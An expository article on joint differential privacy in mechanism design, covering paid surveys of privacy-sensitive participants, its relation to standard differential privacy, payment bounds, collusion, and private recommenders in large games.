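# Joint differential privacy when one analyst collects data from many strategic people

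## What is the setting, and what does differential privacy promise?

Joint differential privacy is a mathematical standard of privacy for computations that publish a result and also return something, such as a payment, to each person who supplied data. Michael Kearns, Mallesh Pai, Aaron Roth and Jonathan Ullman introduced it in a 2014 paper on games with many players, as a relaxation of an older standard called differential privacy. Researchers have since applied it to data collection in which an analyst wants an accurate statistic from people who care about their privacy and can lie about their data. The rest of the theory comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules and payments to bring about a desired outcome.

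### A survey of 1,000 people

Suppose an analyst asks 1,000 people a yes-or-no question that many would rather not answer. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (Ghosh, Ligett and colleagues, 2014) uses the example of AIDS among university professors. Each participant sends the analyst a report, which is a yes, a no or a refusal. The analyst adds up the reports, publishes an estimate of the share of yes answers, and pays each participant. Everyone can see the estimate, which is the public output, but only the analyst and the recipient can see each payment.

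Ghosh and colleagues assume that participants trust the analyst but worry about what outsiders and other participants could learn about their answers. In the worst case, an observer reads the published estimate, persuades 999 of the 1,000 participants to disclose their payments, and uses the estimate and those payments to guess the remaining participant's answer.

Publishing the exact share would be unsafe even without payments. If the analyst announces 312 yes answers and an observer knows that 311 of the other 999 people said yes, subtraction gives the remaining answer, and a larger group would not prevent this. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes the same attack on a medical database, using two innocent-looking questions: how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, and how many people not named X have it.

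### Differential privacy and its tools

The remedy is to blur the count with random noise, and differential privacy is a way of stating how much blurring is enough. The original definition appeared in 2006; its journal version is Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*. In the form most common today, a randomised computation M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

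Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come only from the computation's randomness, so the condition does not depend on where the data came from or what an observer already knows.

Neighbouring datasets differ in one person's data. This can mean either that one person's record changes while the number of records stays fixed, or that one record is added or removed. Charest and Drechsler (2026), in *Differential Privacy and its Application to Survey Data*, call these the bounded and unbounded versions. Work on strategic participants generally uses the bounded version, because the question is what happens when one known person changes their report. Changing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a computation that is ε-private in the unbounded sense may be only 2ε-private in the bounded sense.

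A small ε means strong privacy. At ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so one person changing her report makes no output more than about 10.5 percent more likely. The slack δ allows small exceptions to this bound. An analyst who picks one of 1,000 participants at random and publishes her answer satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/1,000, yet exposes someone's answer every time. Dwork and colleagues reject this kind of "lottery", so δ should be far below 1/n, where n is the number of participants. The guarantee is called pure when δ = 0.

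The amount of noise a statistic needs depends on its sensitivity, the most that changing one report can change the statistic. A count of yes answers has sensitivity 1. The standard recipe adds noise from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero and has density proportional to e^(−|y|/λ), where the scale λ is the sensitivity divided by ε. For the count, λ is 1/ε. This works because changing one report shifts the true count by at most 1, and shifting the density by 1 changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^(1/λ), which is e^ε.

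In the survey, ε = 0.1 requires Laplace noise of scale 1/0.1 = 10 people. The average size of Laplace noise equals its scale, so the published count is off by 10 people on average, or one percentage point out of 1,000. The error exceeds 30 people in about one survey in twenty. This is tolerable because the noise is about as large as the sampling error. If the 1,000 participants are a random sample from a large population in which 30 percent would say yes, both have a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. The noise on the count stays the same size however many people take part, so its effect on the share shrinks as the survey grows.

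Two further properties make the definition easy to use. The first, called post-processing, is that anything someone computes from a differentially private output, without going back to the data, is just as private. The analyst can divide the noisy count by 1,000, round it, or replace an impossible share of −0.4 percent with zero without weakening the privacy guarantee.

The second property is composition. When an analyst runs several private computations on the same people, the values of ε add up, and so do the values of δ. Ten noisy counts, each with ε = 0.1, give a weaker combined guarantee of ε = 1, because an observer could average them and cancel much of the noise. Composition matters more here than in an ordinary survey because payments can also reveal information. If other people's payments depend on a participant's report, those payments add to her total ε and δ.

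### What ε means to a participant

A participant may well care what an observer will believe about her after seeing the output, and pure differential privacy limits how much that belief can change. By Bayes' rule, the observer's odds that she said yes, after seeing the output, equal the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of the output's probability if she said yes to its probability if she said no. For an observer who already knows everyone else's answers, pure differential privacy keeps this ratio between e^(−ε) and e^ε, so the odds can change by at most a factor of e^ε in either direction.

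| ε | An observer who starts at 10% ends between | An observer who starts at 50% ends between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1% and 10.9% | 47.5% and 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% and 15.5% | 37.8% and 62.2% |
| 1 | 3.9% and 23.2% | 26.9% and 73.1% |
| 3 | 0.6% and 69.1% | 4.7% and 95.3% |

Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, illustrate the first row with employees who must say whether they feel supported by their manager and who fear retaliation if they say no. If the manager thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a particular employee said no, that estimate will stay between 48 and 52 percent after the manager reads the noisy summary. They also point out that an (ε, δ) guarantee is often misread as meaning that the pure guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ, which is incorrect. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 10^(−7), they can show that the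 manager's estimate stays in that interval with probability at least 99 percent.

This bound limits what an observer learns from one person's report, but not what he learns about people in general. In Dwork and Roth's example, an insurer reads a study showing that smoking causes cancer and may raise a smoker's premiums. Any increase would have happened even if the smoker had stayed out of the study, so it is not a leak under differential privacy. Likewise, if an observer guessed that 5 percent of the answers were yes and learns from the survey that 30 percent were, he will revise his opinion of every professor he knows, including those who were not surveyed.

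One way to separate the two effects is to compare the observer's conclusions with and without the person's data. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) proves that under ε-differential privacy the two sets of conclusions differ by at most e^ε − 1, about 0.105 at ε = 0.1, whatever the observer knew beforehand. The bound on odds, however, requires people's records to be independent of one another if the observer does not know everyone else's data, as *Prior-itizing Privacy* (2023) notes in its review of earlier results. Families violate this condition. If four members of a household always give the same answer, the public output responds to all four at once, and the odds can change by a factor of up to e^(4ε). At ε = 0.1, an observer who starts at 50 percent could then reach 60 percent.

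Expressing ε as odds also seems to help people decide. *What Are the Chances?* (Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2023) tested several explanations on 963 respondents and found that odds-based ones worked better than those that show example outputs or gloss over ε. Respondents who received information about ε were less willing to share their data when the protection was weaker, as models of privacy-sensitive participants assume. The acceptable value of ε remains a matter of judgement, and Charest and Drechsler report little consensus on it. The US standards agency NIST issued official advice on assessing such guarantees only recently, in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

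### Types, strategies and equilibrium

Now suppose that participants choose how to respond. Each has a private type, meaning the facts that she knows and the analyst does not. In the survey, her type consists of her true answer and a cost coefficient c, which measures how much she minds a loss of privacy. A strategy is a rule that turns a type into an action, which here is reporting yes, reporting no or declining. For example, one strategy is to tell the truth if c is below $200 and decline otherwise.

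Her utility is her payment minus her privacy cost. Differential privacy limits that cost, and Pai and Roth (2013) show why in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, using an equivalent definition. Under this definition, however we assign non-negative values to the possible outputs, changing one report changes the expected value by a factor of at most e^ε. Suppose a participant expects her future dealings with people who may read the survey, such as employers and insurers, to be worth $200 to her. At ε = 0.1, her report can change that expected value by about $20. The simplest models therefore bound the privacy cost by c times ε, where c corresponds to the $200 in this example; others use different forms. In the paid survey, ε is the level of joint differential privacy, which doesn't restrict how her own payment depends on her report, because nobody else sees that payment. A payment of $25 would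 then leave this participant at least $5 better off.

A participant's expected earnings may depend on what the others do, and she does not know their types. She bases her beliefs about them on the probability distribution from which the types come, which the models assume everyone knows, and on her own true answer. Someone whose true answer is yes, for example, may have reason to think yes answers more common. A set of strategies, one for each participant, is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium if nobody can raise her expected utility by changing her own strategy, given her beliefs and the others' strategies. In an η-approximate equilibrium, she may be able to gain by changing her strategy, but never more than η. The analyst hopes to make truth-telling an η-approximate equilibrium. If η is ten cents, nobody can then expect to gain more than ten cents by lying or refusing to take part when the others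 tell the truth. This is weaker than making truth-telling best whatever the others do, since a participant who expects the others to lie may have good reason to lie as well.

Participation is also voluntary. A mechanism, meaning the analyst's computation together with the payment rule, is individually rational if every participant can expect a utility of at least zero from truthful participation. *Truthful Linear Regression* (Cummings, Ioannidis and Ligett, 2015) lists this as one of four aims, along with a truthful equilibrium, an accurate estimate and a small budget, meaning the sum of all payments. These aims conflict, because more noise lowers everyone's privacy cost, and so the payments needed, but makes the estimate less accurate. If cost coefficients have no upper limit, no finite payment will persuade everyone to take part, as Ghosh and colleagues point out. Mechanisms therefore tend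 to use a threshold τ and are designed so that only people with a cost coefficient below τ need to be persuaded to take part and tell the truth. *Truthful High Dimensional Sparse Linear Regression* (2024) still uses threshold strategies of this kind.

### Staying out and lying

Two different things can now go wrong with the survey, and the remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

People may decline to take part, which can bias the result. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 people would truthfully say yes, and that the analyst offers everyone a flat $20. People with something to hide will tend to have higher cost coefficients, so suppose that 90 percent of the 700 no-people accept but only 40 percent of the 300 yes-people do. The analyst then collects 630 no answers and 120 yes answers, and estimates the share of yes answers at 16 percent when the truth is 30 percent. This 14-point error is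 much larger than the one point due to privacy noise. Pai and Roth point out that, in general, a fixed price gathers data only from people who value their privacy at less than that price.

Asking people for their cost coefficients in order to tailor the offers already reduces their privacy, because a high cost is itself a clue to the answer. People may also misstate their costs. Arpita Ghosh and Aaron Roth, who first posed the survey problem in this form, proved that no individually rational mechanism that asks for costs and makes finite payments can produce a useful estimate when costs are as revealing as answers and the analyst has no prior knowledge of either. The survey that Ghosh and colleagues designed in 2014 does not ask for costs.

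People may also take part and lie. Most earlier research excluded this by assuming that the analyst could verify the data, for instance by drawing it from a medical record once the participant consents. That is sometimes realistic. In the setting Cummings and colleagues describe, the analyst can measure a participant's physical characteristics or read them off an identity card, but cannot check her answer to a question about her habits. They name two motives for misreporting such an answer: to collect a larger payment and to hide the truth from whoever sees the results. In the survey, if all 1,000 people accept the $20 but a third of the 300 whose true answer is yes say no, the analyst finds 20 percent instead of 30 and sees no sign of the error. Raising the fee would not help, because a flat fee pays a liar as much as an honest participant.

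## How does joint differential privacy differ from the standard definition?

To reward honest answers, an analyst will want to pay people based on what they report. Standard differential privacy limits how much Ann's payment can depend on her report, because it covers everything the computation returns, including that payment. When protecting Ann, joint differential privacy excludes only her own payment, which it treats as hidden from others, and still covers everyone else's.

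### The definition in two forms

*Mechanism Design in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2014) defines joint differential privacy for mechanisms that take a report from each of n people and return a private output to each, in this case a recommended action in a game. *Jointly Private Convex Programming* (Hsu, Huang and colleagues, 2014) gives a more everyday example. On a hot day, an electricity company wants to switch off air conditioners in turn. Customers report when they will be at home, and the company sends each of them a schedule. A good schedule for Ann runs her air conditioner while she is in, so anyone who sees it learns something about her hours. The company can't avoid that, but it can keep Ann's hours from showing in other people's schedules.

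Write D for the list of all n reports, M(D) for the list of n outputs, and M(D)₋ᵢ for the same list without participant i's output. M is (ε, δ)-jointly differentially private if, for every participant i, every pair D and D′ that differ only in i's report, and every set S of possible outputs for the other n − 1 people,

Pr[M(D)₋ᵢ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′)₋ᵢ ∈ S] + δ.

Data collection also produces a public output, so Ghosh and colleagues and Cummings and colleagues let the mechanism return a pair (o, π), where o is the published estimate and π = (π₁, …, πₙ) is the list of payments. Others can see o and π₋ᵢ, the list of all payments except participant i's. In the table, (o, π) comes from D and (o′, π′) from D′, where D and D′ again differ only in i's report.

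| What the mechanism returns | Standard differential privacy | Joint differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| A private output for each person | Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ | Pr[M(D)₋ᵢ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′)₋ᵢ ∈ S] + δ |
| An estimate o and payments π | Pr[(o, π) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[(o′, π′) ∈ S] + δ | Pr[(o, π₋ᵢ) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[(o′, π′₋ᵢ) ∈ S] + δ |

The formula omits the payment of whoever's report changes, so it omits Ann's payment when her report changes but includes it when Ben's does. Her payment can therefore depend on her own report as strongly as the analyst likes, but a change in Ben's report must barely affect it.

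The two rows describe the same condition when there are at least two participants. The lower row becomes the upper one if the pair (o, πᵢ) is treated as participant i's private output. Deleting Ann's pair removes her payment but not the estimate o, because everyone else's pair also contains o.

This step doesn't require measuring privacy with ε and δ. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) also leaves each person's own output out of the comparison, so that output "can change arbitrarily", but it uses zero-concentrated differential privacy, a variant that measures the difference between two output distributions in another way.

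### How the two definitions are related

Standard privacy implies joint privacy with the same ε and δ. For any set T of possible values of (o, π₋ᵢ), let S be the set of full outputs (o, π) that land in T when we delete πᵢ. Then (o, π₋ᵢ) is in T exactly when (o, π) is in S, so the standard bound for S is the joint bound for T. This is another case of post-processing, since deleting a payment cannot make an output less private.

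Joint privacy implies standard privacy for the published estimate o. If the set T restricts only o and allows any payments, the joint bound becomes the ordinary bound on o. This holds for every participant, so the estimate is (ε, δ)-differentially private. Switching to the joint definition therefore doesn't make the published estimate more accurate. At ε = 0.1, for example, the count of yes answers still needs about as much noise as before. The joint definition loosens only the limits on payments.

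Joint differential privacy does not imply standard differential privacy for the whole output. Suppose a mechanism publishes nothing and returns each person's report to her. Changing Ann's report has no effect on what anyone else receives, so the mechanism is jointly private with ε = 0 and δ = 0, the strongest possible guarantee. Now let S be the set of full outputs in which Ann receives "yes". Its probability is 1 if she reported yes and 0 if she reported no. With δ = 0, the standard definition would require 1 ≤ e^ε · 0, which is false for every ε. The mechanism meets the standard definition only with δ = 1, and every mechanism does that. Hsu and colleagues note more generally that outputs are "trivially" jointly private when each depends only on its recipient's own data. A mechanism that publishes nothing and pays $25 for a yes and $15 for a no is jointly private for the same reason.

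The two definitions coincide when there are no private outputs, because there is no payment to Ann to leave out. They also coincide when everyone receives the same flat fee whatever they report, because the fee carries no information. The choice between the definitions therefore matters only when the analyst pays people different amounts.

### What standard privacy does to payments

Suppose that payments lie between 0 and P and that the analyst insists on standard ε-differential privacy for the whole output, each person's own payment included. Fix the other participants' reports. Let a be Ann's expected payment if she tells the truth and b her expected payment if she lies. The version of the definition that Pai and Roth use, in which one report changes any non-negative expected value by at most a factor of e^ε, gives b ≥ e^(−ε) · a. By lying she forfeits

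a − b ≤ (1 − e^(−ε)) · a ≤ (1 − e^(−ε)) · P.

With P = $10 and ε = 0.1, this is about 95 cents. The inequality holds for every combination of other people's reports, so it also holds on average over whatever Ann believes about them. Allowing a slack δ adds at most δP.

Even 95 cents is too generous. The amount by which Ann's payment falls short of $10 is also non-negative, so its expected value can't change by more than a factor of e^ε either, which gives P − b ≤ e^ε · (P − a). Putting the two constraints together yields

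a − b ≤ P · (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1),

or about 50 cents. The analyst would reach this limit by paying Ann $10 with probability 52.5 percent if she tells the truth and 47.5 percent if she lies. The same 52.5 percent appears in a result from Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2014), in *Private Pareto Optimal Exchange*: an ε-private computation that takes in one bit and returns one bit cannot return the right one with probability above e^ε/(e^ε + 1) for both possible inputs.

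Under joint privacy neither limit applies. If the analyst had some way of recognising a lie, Ann could lose the full $10.

### Is the relaxation necessary?

Several papers treat this as conclusive. Ghosh and colleagues write that a mechanism with standard differential privacy over payments "clearly cannot incentivize truthful reporting", and Cummings and colleagues call the relaxation "necessary". Chen, Egerstedt and Wang (2025) also argue, in *Ensuring Truthfulness in Distributed Aggregative Optimization*, that conventional differential privacy eliminates the incentive to be truthful. *Truthful High Dimensional Sparse Linear Regression* makes the weaker claim that the standard requirement is "quite strict".

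The arithmetic favours the milder wording. Fifty cents is not zero, and an analyst who finds it too small can raise P. How far P must rise depends on what Ann saves by lying. If her privacy cost were the same whichever answer she sent, a tiny incentive would be enough to keep her honest. But someone who is hiding an illness may well feel safer after sending a false no. In the worst case, the truth costs her the full cε and the lie costs nothing, so the incentive a − b has to be at least cε. Since a − b is at most (1 − e^(−ε)) · a, her average payment for telling the truth must satisfy

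a ≥ cε / (1 − e^(−ε)),

and the right-hand side is larger than c for every positive ε. The sharper bound adds that the largest possible payment, P, must be more than 2c. For a participant with c = $200 the figures are as follows.

| ε | Highest privacy cost, cε | Least average payment under standard privacy | Least possible value of P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | $316 | $433 |
| 0.1 | $20 | $210 | $400 |
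| 0.01 | $2 | $201 | $400 |

Under the standard definition, stronger privacy reduces people's privacy costs but barely reduces what the analyst must pay them. Lowering ε shrinks the privacy cost and the incentive a payment creates at the same rate, so the analyst must still pay each person at least $200, whether that person's cost is $20 or $2. For 1,000 such participants at ε = 0.1, payments total at least $210,000, while privacy costs total at most $20,000. Joint differential privacy imposes no such minimum, so payments can fall along with privacy costs.

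The floor on the average payment holds only if payments are non-negative. An analyst who could fine people might bring the average down to $20 at ε = 0.1, but only by making each participant gamble between winning about $210 and losing about $190, which few survey respondents would agree to.

Payments can also work under the standard definition. *The Value of Privacy* (Wang, Ying and Zhang, 2016) studies participants who do not trust the analyst at all. Each participant holds a yes-or-no opinion that matches some unknown fact with probability θ, and she randomises her answer before sending it. Anything the analyst computes from the answers, including the participant's own payment, is therefore private in the standard sense with respect to her true opinion. The analyst pays her more when her answer agrees with the majority of the others, and in equilibrium participants send informative answers.

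However, Wang and colleagues prove a high lower limit on the expected payment per person. For a privacy cost of cε, the limit tends to 2c/(2θ − 1) as ε goes to zero. With c = $200 and θ = 0.8, it is about $688 at ε = 0.1 and falls only to about $667 as ε shrinks further. A trusted analyst using joint differential privacy could pay the same participants far less. Suppose the majority is clear enough that noise rarely changes it, and that each participant, whatever her own opinion, sees an 80 percent chance that the majority shares it. Paying slightly over $67 for agreement and nothing otherwise gives a truthful participant about $53 on average, or $33 after a privacy cost of $20. Someone who answers at random has no privacy cost but averages slightly less, also about $33, and a liar averages $13.

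People who randomise their own answers don't have to trust the analyst with the true ones, but the estimate is less accurate. If 1,000 people each do this at ε = 0.1, the randomising alone gives the estimated share a standard deviation of about 32 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when a trusted analyst adds noise to the total.

A trusted analyst could keep the accuracy and still satisfy the standard definition by splitting ε in half. The analyst uses one half to publish a noisy count and the other to flip each report at random, with a probability slightly under one half. Each person's payment then depends only on their flipped report and the noisy count, so by composition the whole output is ε-differentially private. At ε = 0.1, the noise on the count doubles to an average of 20 people, and the flipping cuts the gap between the payments for truth and for lies to about one fortieth.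 Any payment rule that rewards the truth, given the noisy count, will still reward it. Standard privacy is therefore possible for a fixed number of participants, but the analyst has to make the rewards about forty times larger to get the same effect.

"Necessary" is correct if the analyst also wants the total payment to approach zero as the survey grows, which is one of the aims of Cummings and colleagues. They bound the privacy cost by cε² instead of cε. If lying saves each person the full cε², the earlier inequality puts the average payment under standard privacy above cε, and the total for n such people above ncε. That total can go to zero only if nε does. But changing all n reports alters the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^(nε). When nε is close to zero, the published estimate therefore has almost the same distribution whether everybody said yes or everybody said no,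 which makes it worthless. Joint privacy leaves room for both a vanishing total and a useful estimate, because payments of the order of cε² add up to ncε². If ε shrinks like n^(−3/4), for instance, that total goes to zero while nε keeps growing.

The relaxation is also necessary when the private output is not money. Kearns and colleagues needed it because a recommended action can reveal a great deal about the person it suits. Suppose each person wants one of two things and the mechanism must give her the right one. Under standard privacy at ε = 0.1, it cannot be guaranteed to succeed more than 52.5 percent of the time, and a larger budget for payments would not raise that limit. The mechanism of Chen and colleagues also needs the relaxation. Its participants, such as electric-car owners who share a charging plan, receive no payments, so the designer cannot raise P. Under standard privacy,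 truth-telling is then close to the best thing a participant can do, but so is every other report, which Pai and Roth describe as a drawback.

### What the others can learn by pooling their information

The joint privacy bound holds even if everyone except Ann colludes against her. The set S in the definition covers combinations of the estimate and all the other payments, so the bound applies to anything the other n − 1 participants can work out by comparing what they received, with or without help from outsiders. It also holds for every dataset D, including those in which the others agreed in advance on reports designed to expose her.

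The 999 other people in the survey could collude against Ann by all reporting no. The true count would then be 1 if Ann said yes and 0 if she said no, but the analyst adds noise with an average size of 10 people before publishing it. If the whole mechanism is jointly private at ε = 0.1, a coalition that thought a yes from Ann was 50 percent likely will end up between 47.5 and 52.5 percent, even after seeing all 999 payments. Smaller groups see only part of this information and can do no better, so the same ε applies to a coalition of any size. Kearns and colleagues require only that Ann not make her own output public.

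Protecting Ann from each of the others separately would be a much weaker guarantee. Suppose the analyst tosses a fair coin and gives Ben a $5 bonus if it lands heads. Cara gets a $5 bonus if the coin lands heads and Ann said yes, or if it lands tails and Ann said no. Ben and Cara each have an even chance of a bonus whatever Ann said, so neither learns anything alone. Together they can work out her answer, because either both or neither get a bonus if she said yes, and only one of them does if she said no. Joint privacy rules out this scheme at every ε, but the weaker condition, which Kannan and colleagues call marginal differential privacy, allows it.

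They introduced that condition because protecting people from coalitions can make outcomes too inefficient. In a kidney exchange, patients arrive with incompatible donors and swap kidneys without money. The set of kidneys is fixed, so if all the other participants pool what they received, they can work out by elimination what kind of kidney the last one got, even if her own output is hidden from them. Kannan and colleagues prove that if a jointly private exchange leaves every participant at least as well off as before, then at ε = 0.1 it cannot reliably avoid outcomes in which roughly 47 percent of people could still gain from further swaps that harm nobody. Under marginal privacy, this share goes to zero as the market grows, provided the number of kidney types stays fixed. A modest supply of spare kidneys, for instance from altruistic donors, makes joint privacy workable again because the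 others can no longer be sure which kidney was left for the last person.

A fixed budget can cause the same problem in a survey. If the analyst announces that payments will total exactly $25,000, the other 999 participants can find Ann's payment by subtracting theirs from the total. Because their payments determine hers, joint privacy for the survey implies standard privacy for the whole output, and the 50-cent limit on a $10 payment applies again. The analyst can avoid this by letting the total vary and keeping both the total and any leftover amount confidential.

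## Does joint differential privacy by itself make people report truthfully?

Joint differential privacy does not by itself make people report truthfully, because it allows a mechanism to pay Ann more for lying. For example, a jointly private mechanism can pay $25 for a yes and $15 for a no, in which case everyone whose true answer is no gains $10 by lying. When people do report honestly under a jointly private mechanism, something else gives them a reason to.

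### Having little to gain from a lie

Before joint differential privacy was defined, McSherry and Talwar observed in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007) that people who have little effect on an outcome have little incentive to lie. Suppose Ann's utility lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the outcome of an ε-differentially private computation. Changing her report changes her expected utility by at most a factor of e^ε, so she can gain at most ε by lying, whatever the others report. If k people agree to lie together, each can gain at most kε.

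But Ann also loses at most ε by lying. If a city uses such a computation to choose the site of a hospital, she is about equally well off whether her report is honest, random or a prank. Even a small reason to lie, such as embarrassment, may then be enough to make her do so.

*Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2010) turns this indifference into a preference for honesty. Most of the time, its mechanism runs a private computation that usually picks a good outcome. The rest of the time, chosen at random, it runs a second procedure that picks poor outcomes but penalizes lying. For a city building several hospitals, the second procedure could choose the sites at random and make each resident use the hospital nearest to the address she reported, so that a liar risks a longer journey. If a liar can gain at most 0.02 from the private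 computation but loses 0.1 on average under the second procedure, running the second procedure one time in five makes honesty strictly best.

Pai and Roth describe a similar remedy for a seller of software who sets a single price by a private computation on the buyers' bids. The seller can make the bids binding, so that anyone who bid more than the price has to buy. A buyer who overstates what the software is worth to her may then have to pay more than that. Both remedies work by tying a person's result closely to her report, which joint privacy permits.

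### A recommender for large games

Kearns and colleagues introduced joint differential privacy to help people coordinate. In their setting, each of n players has a type, which describes what that player wants, and must choose an action, such as a route to work, without knowing the others' types. A recommender collects types from the players willing to reveal them and privately suggests an action to each. It cannot pay players or force them to take part or follow its suggestions.

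The approach requires a large game, in which a player's action changes anyone else's utility by at most a small amount γ, typically about 1/n. Her action can still greatly affect her own utility. For example, a driver who picks a bad route may lose half an hour, but she barely delays anyone else.

The obvious design, which computes an equilibrium from the reported types and tells each player her part in it, can fail. Kearns and colleagues show this with an example in which 1,001 people must choose between the beach and the mountains. For each person, let p be the share of the others who go to the beach. A beach lover gets 10p at the beach and 5(1 − p) in the mountains. A mountain lover gets 5p at the beach and 10(1 − p) in the mountains. Everyone going to the beach is an equilibrium, because anyone who went to the mountains alone would get nothing. Everyone going to the mountains is also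 an equilibrium, for the same reason.

A recommender might send everyone to the beach if mountain lovers outnumber beach lovers among those who reported, and to the mountains otherwise. With 501 mountain lovers and 500 beach lovers, everyone goes to the beach and each mountain lover gets 5. But if one mountain lover opts out, the numbers are equal, so the recommender sends the others to the mountains, where she can join them and get 10. Every mountain lover has this incentive to opt out, even though one person's choice of destination changes anyone else's payoff by at most 0.01.

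This rule is deliberately perverse, and a recommender that followed the majority would remove the temptation to misreport. But the difficulty is general. Kearns and colleagues point out that finding the best correlated equilibrium by some criterion means solving a linear program, whose solution can jump when its inputs change slightly.

The recommender can smooth out the jump by adding Laplace noise of scale 20 to the difference between the two counts before it decides. One report can shift the difference by at most 2, so the decision is private with ε = 0.1. A mountain lover who opts out now raises the chance that the others go to the mountains only from 47.6 to 50 percent. That increase is worth at most about 0.12 to her, and she no longer finds out where they are going.

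### Why players opt in and obey

In that example everyone receives the same suggestion. Usually the suggestions have to differ, and the recommender draws them from a correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over lists of actions, one for each player, such that nobody can gain by departing from her suggested action if the others follow theirs. With traffic lights, for example, a driver who sees green does best to go if the cross traffic stops at red.

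In an α-approximate correlated equilibrium, a player may be able to gain by departing from her suggestions, but by no more than α on average. Write aᵢ for the action suggested to player i, a₋ᵢ for the actions suggested to everyone else, and uᵢ for her utility. The condition is that for every player i, and every rule f that replaces each suggested action with an action of her choice,

E[uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ E[uᵢ(f(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ)] − α.

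The theorem of Kearns and colleagues has two main conditions. The recommender must be (ε, δ)-jointly private, with opting out counted as one of the possible reports, and its suggestions must form an α-approximate correlated equilibrium whatever the players' types are. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, it is then an η-approximate Bayes–Nash equilibrium for everyone to opt in and obey, with

η = α + ε + δ.

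To prove it, suppose that everyone except Ann opts in and obeys. If Ann opts in and disobeys, she gains at most α, by the definition of the equilibrium. Her other option is to opt out and take some action b. Compare this first with opting in and taking b regardless of the suggestion, which is a form of disobedience and so gains her at most α. If she now opts out but still takes b, her utility can change only because the others receive different suggestions. Joint privacy limits that change:

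E_in[u(b, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ e^(−ε) · E_out[u(b, a₋ᵢ)] − δ ≥ E_out[u(b, a₋ᵢ)] − ε − δ.

Here E_in and E_out are her expected utilities when she opts in and when she opts out. The last step holds because e^(−ε) is at least 1 − ε and utility is at most 1. Opting out therefore gains her at most α + ε + δ. The argument works for every combination of the other players' types, so it holds whatever Ann believes about them.

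This proof uses privacy only to show that Ann cannot gain much by manipulating what the others do. She has a reason to obey because the equilibrium makes the suggestion good for her.

### Computing the suggestions

Kearns and colleagues find an equilibrium by simulating T rounds of play. In the first round, each simulated player chooses among her k actions with equal probability. After every round, the algorithm calculates how well each action would have done for each player and adds Laplace noise to the results. It then uses a no-regret learning rule to shift each player's probabilities towards the actions that did well. This rule ensures that over many rounds a player could have gained almost nothing by consistently replacing one action with another, so the average of the simulated play is an approximate correlated equilibrium.

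Ann's type can affect the other players only through the noisy figures. It has no effect in the first round, when everyone plays at random. After that it may change her own play completely, but in a large game this shifts anyone else's figures by at most γ, and the noise hides a shift of that size. By composition, the noise has to protect her across about nkT figures. A sharper composition rule, which uses the slack δ, lets the noise grow with √(nkT) instead of nkT. Extra rounds require more noise in each round, but averaging over the rounds cancels the increase.

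When γ is 1/n and the number of actions is fixed, the equilibrium error α is about 1/(ε√n), ignoring logarithms. A smaller ε leaves less to gain from opting out but makes the suggestions less accurate. The sum ε + 1/(ε√n) is smallest at ε = n^(−1/4), where it equals 2n^(−1/4). The temptation to deviate therefore shrinks toward zero as the game grows, but halving it takes sixteen times as many players.

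The constants are also large. With a million players, two actions each, and both δ and the failure probability (the chance that the algorithm misses its stated accuracy) at 1 percent, the proof's bound on what a player can gain by deviating exceeds 1, the whole range of utility, for every ε. This is a worst-case bound, so the algorithm may do much better in a particular game, but the theorem does not guarantee it. For games with very many actions, such as choosing a route through a city, Kearns and colleagues give a second algorithm whose error grows only with the logarithm of k, but its running time grows exponentially.

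No other algorithm could be much more accurate at a fixed ε. Kearns and colleagues prove that in some two-action games with γ of about 1/n, every jointly private algorithm has an equilibrium error of at least order 1/√(n log n). In their proof, each of n people holds a secret bit, 0 or 1, and becomes a player whose utility is highest when she plays her own bit. A second group of players represents subset-sum queries, which ask what fraction of the n people are in a given subset and hold a 1. These players do best when their actions match the true answers, so anyone who sees their equilibrium actions can learn the answers.

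When one person's bit changes, joint privacy covers all the second group's actions together, so the answers are differentially private in the ordinary sense. Earlier research had shown that private answers to many subset-sum queries cannot all be very accurate, so the equilibrium cannot be too exact. This result applies to the equilibrium error at a fixed ε. It does not settle whether a better design could reduce the total temptation below n^(−1/4).

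### When players can lie about their types

The theorem allows Ann to opt out or to disobey, but not to opt in and lie, because Kearns and colleagues assume that the recommender can verify the type of anyone who opts in. This assumption is reasonable for a navigation device that knows where the car is, or for firms that face legal penalties for misstating facts about themselves. But it rules out lying, which the analyst of a sensitive survey has to worry about.

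*Robust Mediators in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2015) shows by example that the assumption matters. A recommender tosses a fair coin and tells Ben to go to the beach or the mountains accordingly, and Ben does not care which. Ann gets 1/2 for going to the beach. She gets a further 1 for being where Ben is if she is sociable, or for being where he isn't if she is unsociable. The recommender always tells a sociable Ann to go to the beach, and it tells an unsociable Ann to go where Ben isn't going.

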